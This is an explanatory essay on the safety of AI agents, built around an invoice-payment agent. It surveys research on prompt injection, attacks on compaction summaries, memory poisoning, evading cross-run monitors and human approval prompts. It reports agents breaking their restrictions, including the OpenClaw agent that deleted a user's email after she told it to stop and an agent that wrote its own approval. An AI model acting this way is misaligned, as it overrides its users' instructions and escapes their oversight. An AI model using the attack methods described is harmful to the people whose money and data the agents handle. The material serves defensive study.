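Whether a false-alarm rate of 29.3% is tolerable depends on the number of runs. An invoice agent that runs every Monday would raise about 15 false alarms a year, which the manager could handle. A company with 1,000 runs a day, ten of them attacks, would get about seven real alarms and 290 false ones each day. Its staff would probably soon start dismissing alarms without looking at them.

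The same study found that an attacker can fool rules about where data came from. A single planted line stopped such a rule from flagging 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. For the invoice agent, a loose rule might accept any account number that appears next to the words "supplier record" somewhere in the run, and a fraudster can write those words in an email. Tying each value to the lookup that returned it stopped all the tested attacks without adding false alarms.

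### When a correct answer goes out of date

Even a complete and genuine record only contains what was true when each tool replied. An agent may check a file or a bank account, spend time on something else, and then act on an answer that is no longer right. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and identifies "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four recurring faults. It also describes a similar flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed. When a user opened an untrusted project, the program could run the project's code before the user had said whether to trust it.

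The first study of these errors in agents was by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. The researchers judged by hand that 56 of them contain a vulnerable gap, where one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They then tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
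- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools, but found only 14% of the vulnerable plans.
- Fusing two tools into one shortened the average gap between check and use from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the one environment tested.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. This result is less convincing than the shorter gap, because the difference is about three runs out of 66 and could easily be chance. The 12% starting figure is also puzzling, because 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may count only what the automatic monitor detected, since 14% of 55 plans is about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

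Web pages change more often than files. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine invented pages and five real websites. In one task, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 while the model is deciding and $700 by the time the agent clicks. All ten agents failed when prices or similar data changed. Three coped with layout changes because they identify a button by its place in the page's code. Most of the others click at a screen position, where an advertisement may have appeared in the meantime.

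Adding a warning about changing pages to one agent's instructions made no measurable difference, which isn't surprising because the page changes after the model has made its decision. Jiang and colleagues then had software watch the page while the model was thinking and cancel the action if anything relevant had changed. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without this check, but had no failures in ten attempts at each once it was added. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and reduced the gap from around ten seconds to 0.13. But pages also change for harmless reasons, so the agent will sometimes stop unnecessarily.

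A check can also catch only changes that appear in the data it compares. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click for an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing a new screenshot with the original just before the click caught all 180 attacks that put a window or a notification in the way. It caught almost none of the attacks that laid an invisible button over a web page, because the two screenshots were identical. Xu's attacker already has a program running on the user's computer, which is a much stronger position than owning a website.

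### Checking again at the moment of payment

Suppose the harness holds the €1,840 payment for the lamps until the manager approves it the next morning. Overnight, the supplier reports that criminals have taken over its account ending in 5531, and a colleague replaces it in the database with one ending in 8846. The agent's context still shows 5531, so the money goes to the old account.

If a supplier changes its details about once a year, at random, the chance of a change is about one in three million during a ten-second gap and about one in 550 during a 16-hour wait for approval. For changes that just happen to fall in the gap, the gap matters mainly when it is long or when many people are editing the same records. These odds don't apply to an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

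The agent can reduce this risk by looking up the account again just before paying, but the account can still change in the shorter gap between that lookup and the payment. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of separate check on a database. When they forced a change into the remaining gap, 45.5% of trials had unsafe results, the same as with no check. When changes came at random times, unsafe results fell to 0.2% or less.

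To close the gap within the company's own records, the check and the payment have to be a single tool call:

```
pay_invoice(invoice 4417, account 5531, amount 1840):
 1  lock the invoice, order and supplier records
 2  if the invoice is unpaid
 3     and the account on file is the one given
 4     and the amount due is the one given:
 5         mark the invoice as paid
 6         send the transfer
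 7         result = "paid"
 8  else:
 9         result = the condition that failed, with its current value
10  unlock the records
11  return result
```

The colleague's change has to wait while the records are locked. If she made it before the lock, line 3 fails and no money is sent. Line 2 also protects a manager who starts the same run again on Tuesday. Line 5 comes before line 6 so that a software crash between them leaves an unpaid invoice marked as paid, which is easier to correct than a second payment.

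The tool checks the facts that matter, not whether anything in the records has changed. Zheng and colleagues compared this approach with a check that blocks the action whenever the record's version number has changed. The version check blocked 80% of harmless changes, such as (in the invoice case) a corrected phone number, while the check of specific conditions blocked none. Both prevented every unsafe change that the conditions covered. But when the researchers added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, the specific check missed all five. If the company's lawyers keep a separate list of suppliers in dispute, `pay_invoice` won't check it unless somebody adds a condition for it. The lock doesn't extend to the bank either, so the tool can't detect a hijacked account that nobody has reported yet.

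Line 9 gives the reason for a refusal, which affects what the agent tries next. In a test with four small open models, agents retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and then saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried it 1.6% of the time when the tool named the failed condition and gave its current value.

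## What is kept and lost between steps and between runs

The `pay_invoice` tool looks up the facts when it makes a payment, so it doesn't matter what the agent remembers. Most restrictions aren't enforced by a tool like this. They work only if the model can still read them, and during a long run the original instructions may no longer be in its context.

### When the context fills up

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that opens several hundred emails may exceed that limit. Most harnesses handle this by compaction. As *Slipstream* (2026) describes it, the agent pauses while a language model writes a summary, then continues with the summary in place of the original context. Some harnesses wait until the context is 90% to 95% full, while others compact much earlier because models work less well with long inputs.

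In the earlier notation, compaction after step 200 does this:

```
before:  c = (x, a₁, o₁, ..., a₂₀₀, o₂₀₀)
after:   c = (summary of x, a₁, o₁, ..., a₂₀₀, o₂₀₀)
```

Suppose that at the end of the quarter a manager tells an invoice agent, "Pay the invoices that match our orders, but ask me before you pay anyone new." Several hundred emails later, the harness compacts the context into a summary. From then on, her instruction reaches the model only as far as the summary repeats it.

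| Information | Where the agent can find it if the summary omits it |
|---|---|
| Which invoices are waiting | The mailbox |
| Which invoices it has paid | The payment record |
| "Ask me before you pay anyone new" | Nowhere |

An agent that has lost the third item can still work through the mailbox, and nothing will look wrong until it pays a new supplier.

Harnesses can also delete old tool results and keep only a note of which tool ran, or save the full history to a file and tell the agent where it is. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on long programming and research tasks and found none that beat an ordinary summary. A saved file probably helps little when a rule is missing from the context, because the agent would have to suspect that something was missing before it looked.

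A summary can also add things that weren't in the history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most instruct the summariser to include decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser wrote from a fact a tool returned. If the summary contains "next, pay invoice 4502", the agent may pay it without checking the order.

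### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that her agent had started deleting her email. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant running on her Mac mini. Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her screenshot shows it running commands to clear out old messages while she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone. She had to run to the computer to stop it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the screenshot.

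Accounts differ on how much email the OpenClaw agent deleted. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted the entire inbox of Meta's safety director, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only a reported attempt at deletion.

Yue concluded that compaction had removed her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation fits the events, but it is an inference, because nobody has published the summary that compaction produced. Yue wasn't certain either. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wrote, "Maybe I missed something". Compaction also doesn't explain why the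 agent kept deleting after she sent messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could have this effect. They filled an inbox with 460 emails and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The harness compacted the context once. A script then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

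The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary left out the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept it. The 100 sessions continued from only 20 different summaries, so the effective sample is smaller than 100. Repeating the restriction just after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email.

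Yue's explanation is therefore plausible. The 13 remaining sessions show that an agent can also break a restriction that it has just read.

### How often restrictions survive

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break one.

| What the context contained | Runs that broke the rule |
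|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| The rule, in the full history | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| A summary plus the exact text of the rule | 0% |

For one model, Chen also tested summaries that differed only in whether they included the rule. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it. This is good evidence that the missing rule, not the length of the run, caused the violations.

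The 30% average combines very different results for different kinds of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to a company, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing secret keys. It had no effect on rules in the developer's standing instructions, which the harness left intact, but raised violations by 50 points when the same rules came from the user. The manager's request to ask before paying anyone new is vulnerable because it is specific to the company and came from the user.

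Chen deliberately used short summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% as the word limit rose from 15 to 300. Violations may therefore be less common in real harnesses.

Estimates of how many restrictions survive vary widely. In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted restrictions into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. With one summariser, 36% of restrictions survived when they came at the start of the conversation, where people usually state them, and 80% survived when they came at the end.

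Salle and colleagues found a much higher rate in 44 real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. That is probably closer to what users of current products see, because the 17% comes mostly from small open models and restrictions unrelated to the surrounding conversation. The summaries lost only 6% of requests for features, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone.

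Losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the last one. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth left out 2.7, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out nearly all three.

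More frequent compaction made no measurable difference to test scores for the two models with the largest context windows in the main comparison, so a developer who looked only at scores would miss the problem. But lost rules didn't start the cheating in these tests, because it began before the first compaction.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

A harness can store restrictions separately and add them back after each compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read every user message and copy any lasting restriction into a register. This preserved 90% to 95% of restrictions. Chen's version, called pinning, added about 47 tokens and prevented every violation in the main test. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions.

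Pinning also defeats most attacks on the summariser. If the invoice fraudster can't persuade the agent to pay, they could instead use the hidden text to instruct the summariser to leave out old policy notes. Chen tried several wordings of this attack against three models without pinning, and the most effective wording for each model led to violations in 65% to 100% of runs.

But pinned rules are still text, and other text can contradict them. When the recent context included a fake operator notice that a new policy had replaced the pinned rules, agents broke those rules in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that a real change of policy has to arrive through a channel that text in the context can't imitate.

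### Drifting with the instructions still in view

Agents can also lose track of their goal when the instructions never leave the context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund with one goal, such as maximising profit. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed for the opposite goal, such as cutting emissions. The drift score compares how much of its budget an agent spends on the right shares with and without this pressure:

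```
drift = share of budget on goal without pressure − share of budget on goal under pressure
```

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, so a higher score means a larger fall. When profit was plainly stated as a goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the models that profit was their only goal lowered the scores significantly. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost entirely to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

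In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave the models a history in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. In a related test, several models recognised the right goal and bought the right shares with new money, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

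This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic, and pinning the goal wouldn't prevent it because the goal was in the context throughout. It matters most when one model takes over another's work. If a cheaper model has been paying invoices with small mismatches all morning, a better model that takes over at noon might keep paying them. The models in both studies are at least about a year old, so the rates may be different for newer models.

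### What one run saves for the next

Many agents save notes at the end of a run and read them at the start of later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process roughly like this, where Mₜ is the memory after run t and xₜ is the user's instruction for that run:

```
start of run t:  context = (xₜ, notes retrieved from Mₜ₋₁)
end of run t:    Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ plus whatever the agent saved
```

Anything a tool returns during a run can end up in M. Suppose the invoice agent reads the fraudster's email, stops because the account numbers differ, and saves a note that the chair supplier now uses the account ending 7702. That run ends safely, but when the real supplier sends a real invoice three weeks later, the agent finds the fraudster's account number in its own notes. A filter that screens incoming mail for attacks can't detect this one, because the fraudster's email is no longer in the context.

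For this attack to work, the agent has to save the false note, retrieve it later and act on it:

```
P(harm) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)
```

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about a user in documents and web pages. GPT-5.5 saved them to memory up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. When models later retrieved the false facts, they took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests. The chance that a saved fact is retrieved depends on how the memory works. It would probably be high for a note about a supplier's bank account, because the agent would look it up by the supplier's name.

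*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested six classes of attack on two agents and measured an average success rate of about 50%. Attacks worked better on agents that saved and retrieved notes more readily. The agents didn't check where a note had come from before using it. Existing defences against prompt injection stopped only some of the attacks.

Memory can preserve good instructions too. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote that it had saved her approval requirement as a permanent rule, according to Windows Central. But compaction can still drop a saved rule after the agent loads it. In Chen's tests, compaction raised the violation rate by 45 percentage points for rules loaded from memory, almost as much as for rules from the user.

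### Why safe runs don't make a safe series

*Safety Does Not Compose*, by Wu and colleagues, considers an agent that works through many runs with nobody watching. It argues that most defences start each run with an empty safety record. If a defence rejects a fraudulent invoice one Monday, it has no record of the rejection the next Monday. The fraudster still has the invoice and can reword it, and any notes the agent saved are still in memory.

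A better monitor may not help. Let V₁ to V_N be everything the monitor sees during N runs. If an attack and an innocent series of runs produce the same views with the same probabilities, then:

```
P(at least one alarm | attack) = P(at least one alarm | innocent series)
```

The monitor needs other evidence, such as a list of the invoices it has rejected, because storing the same views for longer doesn't help. Wu and colleagues assume that the views match exactly, which may not hold in real attacks. For instance, the monitor might notice the planted pieces when the agent retrieves them from memory.

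An obvious remedy is to carry a risk score from run to run and let it fade:

```
Rᵢ = max(rᵢ, γ × Rᵢ₋₁)
```

Here rᵢ is the risk detected in run i, Rᵢ is the score carried forward, and γ is the fraction of the score that remains after each run. The software blocks risky actions while R is at or above a threshold θ. With γ at 0.7 and θ at 0.5, a warning of 0.8 fades to 0.56 after one run and 0.39 after two, at which point the block ends. If the warning has strength ρ, the attacker has to wait k runs:

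```
k = floor( ln(ρ/θ) / ln(1/γ) ) + 1
```

Raising γ to 0.95 lengthens the wait from two runs to ten. But the wait doesn't grow with the length of the series, so a patient attacker can always wait that long.

### LoopHarness and its bound

Wu and colleagues built LoopHarness, software that surrounds an ordinary agent and keeps a safety record across runs. After certain violations that fixed rules can detect, such as a rejected task returning without new approval, it permanently sets γ to 1 so that the score never fades. Neither a large but legitimate payment nor uncertainty in the model that checks the agent's work raises the score.

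LoopHarness also keeps a list of rejected tasks, a count of suspicious irreversible actions and a memory log that reveals tampering. A note from an outsider can't become trusted in this log without a signed approval, which would help against the false note about the chair supplier.

Under certain assumptions, LoopHarness limits the average number of unauthorised irreversible actions in a series of any length:

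```
E[U] ≤ (B + m − 1) + m/δ

U = unauthorised irreversible actions in the whole series
E = the average over many such series
B = suspicious irreversible actions that trigger a halt
m = most irreversible actions possible in one run
δ = lowest chance that the checking model catches a run with an
    unauthorised irreversible action that the fixed rules accepted
```

The first part covers actions that the fixed rules reject but happen anyway. The count can be B − 1 when LoopHarness checks it, and up to m more actions can follow before the next check. The second part covers actions that the rules accept. If the checking model catches each run of such actions with a probability of at least δ, it will catch one and halt after at most 1/δ such runs on average, and each can contain up to m actions.

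With B and m both at 3 and δ at 50%, the limit is 5 + 6 = 11 actions. If δ is only 1%, the limit is 5 + 300 = 305. The invoice agent makes 156 payments a year, so that limit would guarantee nothing in the first year. The first part of the sum holds even if an attacker controls the checking model, provided that LoopHarness monitors every irreversible action and nobody can lower its count. The second part covers actions that fit the permissions the manager wrote down but not what she meant, and it depends on δ, which nobody has measured.

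### What the tests found

The cleanest test compared the three ways of handling the risk score. The attacker triggered one warning, waited, and then tried an action the warning should have blocked. Each percentage comes from 200 attempts.

| Runs between the warning and the attempt | Score resets each run | Score fades | Score never fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% succeed | 0% succeed | 0% succeed |
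| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

The fading score failed after exactly two runs, as the formula predicts for these settings.

LoopHarness was tested against 1,000 attacks of five types, all of which depend on events in earlier runs or on records kept outside the task. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against the other configurations. LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the matching harmless tasks, about the same as an unprotected agent.

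This comparison heavily favours LoopHarness. Wu and colleagues designed the attacks and aimed each type at one of LoopHarness's five components. Removing a component raised the success rate of its matching attack by at least 96 percentage points. The other defences were built for single runs and mostly lacked the records needed to detect these violations. For example, one type of attack involves resubmitting a finished task, which a defence can't recognise without a list of finished tasks.

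Another set of attacks left evidence inside individual runs, which gave the other defences a fairer chance. These attacks got past the baseline in 6.2% of ten-run series, and LoopHarness let none of the 485 through, a real but much smaller improvement. Wu and colleagues used only one assignment of models, so the results may not carry over to others.

### The cost of never forgetting

A record that never fades also preserves false alarms. LoopHarness didn't halt by mistake in any of 97 harmless ten-run series, but by the same reasoning as for zero successful attacks, the true rate could still be about 3% per series. At that rate, an invoice agent that runs weekly would have roughly a 15% chance of a mistaken halt within a year.

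Attackers can also trigger the permanent warning deliberately. When Wu and colleagues tested an attacker with only this aim, none of the affected series completed all its tasks, although every series did with the single-run defence alone. LoopHarness refers a problem to a person through a forced halt, and it recorded none in these series. A competitor of the chair supplier might therefore be able to block payments to the supplier with one forged message, and the manager might find out only when the supplier complained.

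LoopHarness has no way to clear a warning. Wu and colleagues recommend letting people clear warnings if they prove who they are, and only for a specific part of the work. The manager could then phone the chair supplier, confirm its account and lift the block on that supplier alone. She would have to lift it outside the agent's context, because an agent that accepted the message "this warning has been cleared" from her would also accept it from the fraudster.

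## What a person can agree to before and during a run

The manager knows much less about what she is agreeing to when she starts a run on Monday morning than when she lifts the block on the chair supplier. When she lifts the block, she has just phoned the supplier and knows which account she is approving.

### Agreeing before the facts exist

The EU's data protection law requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (quoted in *Can AI agents make law?*, 2026) and lets people withdraw it later. The law covers personal data, not supplier payments, but its conditions are a useful test for any run. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current ways of asking for consent work poorly for agents, because one broad request can set off a chain of smaller actions while the user is away.

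In the invoice run, much of the difficulty is timing:

| Moment | What the manager can know | What she can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Her instruction and the agent's tools | Everything |
| After step 4 | The payee, the amount and the matching order | The payment |
| After step 5 | That the money has gone | Later payments |

Her agreement can become specific only just before the payment, which is also her last chance to withdraw it.

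Withdrawing also requires software that allows it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no setting for revoking access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when reopened. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, although they had set that permission to "Needs approval". Both products may have changed since.

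### Four ways to ask

| Form of agreement | What the manager sees | What stays open | When she must agree again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Each tool call, such as "pay €1,840 to the account ending 5531" | How earlier steps led to this call | At every action |
| A plan | The procedure, before the agent opens any mail | Payees, amounts and the number of invoices | When the agent wants to leave the plan |
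| Limits | Permitted suppliers, amounts and dates | Which payments the agent makes within them | When a payment would break a limit, or the limits expire |
| Material changes | Only exceptions, such as a new bank account | Everything that doesn't count as an exception | When an exception occurs |

The fraudster's invoice for €2,250 shows how these forms differ. A prompt for every action would display the account ending in 7702, which would look fine unless the manager remembered that the real one ends in 3318. A plan to pay the account on file would rule out the payment if the agent followed the plan. Limiting payments to accounts on file would also block it, but limiting the amount wouldn't, because €2,250 is an ordinary sum.

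Under the last form, the manager would get a question about the mismatch if someone had listed a changed account as a material change. If the model decides what is material, the planted sentence could lead it to classify the change as immaterial, and the manager would get no question.

### Approving every action

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action by default. It reported that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

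Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that can change almost anything on a computer.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. In all, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program.

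The share with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if they approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

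Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue is probably only part of the explanation, because even early in a session the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would help, but not enough if the drop from 17% to 5% is a fair guide to the effect of fatigue.

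### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the results support that change. With 1,053 testers, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so the larger doubt is whether the testers behaved like ordinary users. They were working on code that wasn't theirs, and a wrong click had no consequences for them. A developer whose own files are at risk might check more carefully. But people who know they are in a test may also be more careful than usual, so the error could go in either direction.

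The decline over a session is also less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused exactly the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than Claude Code's users do. A user who rejects a plan may also only want a different approach. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting dangerous ones.

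Independent surveys support the general picture. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

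Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents approved without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so they can't give a rate for developers in general.

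Salerno and colleagues warn that people who repeatedly approve requests may be doing so from fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Someone who selects "don't ask again" because they are tired still gives the agent a standing permission.

### What a better prompt can do

Approval prompts often leave out facts people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking setup script permits whatever code is inside it.

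Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested better prompts in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one example, similar to the invoice agent, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

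The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt, 20 people to each. Everyone judged twelve requests, six of which were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
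| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quoted the user's restriction. One sentence just above the buttons stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. People had to judge for themselves whether sending it would break the restriction.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two versions was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. When a violation depended on several linked steps, both versions did equally badly, and 7 of 30 unsafe requests were approved with each version. The consequence sentence also has to be accurate, because the manager gets a clear but misleading prompt if the software that tracks the file's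 history misses a step.

Good approval prompts take longer to read, which is a reason to use fewer of them. At 33 seconds each, approving 60 actions would take the manager 33 minutes, while approving three payments would take less than two minutes.

### Approving a plan

A plan lets the manager correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but a sensible plan can still go wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment and a travel booking. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

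Participants fixed some flawed plans by editing them but made some good ones worse. They also tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible. Of 717 tasks with a top-quality plan, 235 still ended in a wrong result, and about half of those failures involved a wrong detail in an otherwise correct action. In the invoice run, a wrong detail could be an amount or an account number. On a task where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary, stepping in during execution raised success from 6% to 23%. These models are now old, and current agents probably fail less often. But a plan written before the agent opens the mail still can't include the account number it will pay.

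The manager could therefore approve the plan and then check the run at a few points. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared a few well-placed checks with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which also cut completion time by 13.5%. The intermediate checks cut it by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early, but made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late.

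A simplified calculation shows how often to check if only time matters. Suppose a check takes C seconds, a step takes t seconds to redo, and the agent makes a mistake at each step with a small probability q. If the person checks every k steps and the agent redoes everything from the mistake onwards, then:

```
extra time per step ≈ C/k + q × t × (k + 1)/2
best interval:      k ≈ √( 2C / (q × t) )
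```

With C at 20 seconds, t at 10 seconds and q at 1%, the best interval is about 20 steps. If the agent makes a quarter as many mistakes, the interval only doubles, to about 40 steps.

The formula assumes that the agent can redo its work. A payment can't be undone, so the check belongs just before it, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues, whose model also minimises time, suggest exploring compulsory checks for high-stakes actions in future work.

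### Approving limits in advance

The manager might let the agent make payments of up to €5,000 each, and €15,000 in total, to suppliers on file until Friday evening. She doesn't know which payments the agent will make, but if software enforces the limits, she knows the worst that can happen. Her agreement is informed if she could accept the agent spending the whole €15,000 badly. Her permission also ends at the deadline, even if she forgets to withdraw it.

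People seem reluctant to set firm limits, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on actions that a model referred to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

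The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve every action and 54% for the group with model review. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. When asked, people approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

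Yan's categories were broad, which may be why so many people chose "ask". "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride they needed. But only 10 of 35 people chose "never read private information", even though it would have blocked nothing useful that day. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. The study had no real money or data at stake, so people may set firmer rules for their own bank accounts.

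### When to ask again

A change is material if it could have altered the manager's answer. For the invoice agent, these events should prompt a new question:

| Event during the run | What her earlier agreement assumed |
|---|---|
| An invoice gives a different account from the one on file | The money goes to the account the company knows |
| The agent wants to create an order | It pays only invoices that already match |
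| Two orders could match one invoice | Her instruction has only one meaning |
| The total would pass €15,000 | The run stays within what she can afford to lose |
| The account on file changes after she approves a payment | The agent uses the details she saw |

Developers want similar interruptions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Respondents who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money were about three times as likely as others to want a warning about excessive use.

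On AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the principal exceeded their instructions less often, although asking may not have been the cause. A bare "no" from the manager, like a refusal from the harness, would leave it unclear whether one action or the whole approach was being rejected. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify which they mean.

### Whether action prompts are worth keeping

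Some developers think that prompts to approve individual actions are worthless. Ahmed (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode*, calls the old prompts "security theater". As evidence, Ahmed gives a personal list of dozens of automatic approvals, each added when Ahmed had stopped reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, reviewing every command also becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Prompts may even do harm if they make a company believe that somebody is checking the agent's actions.

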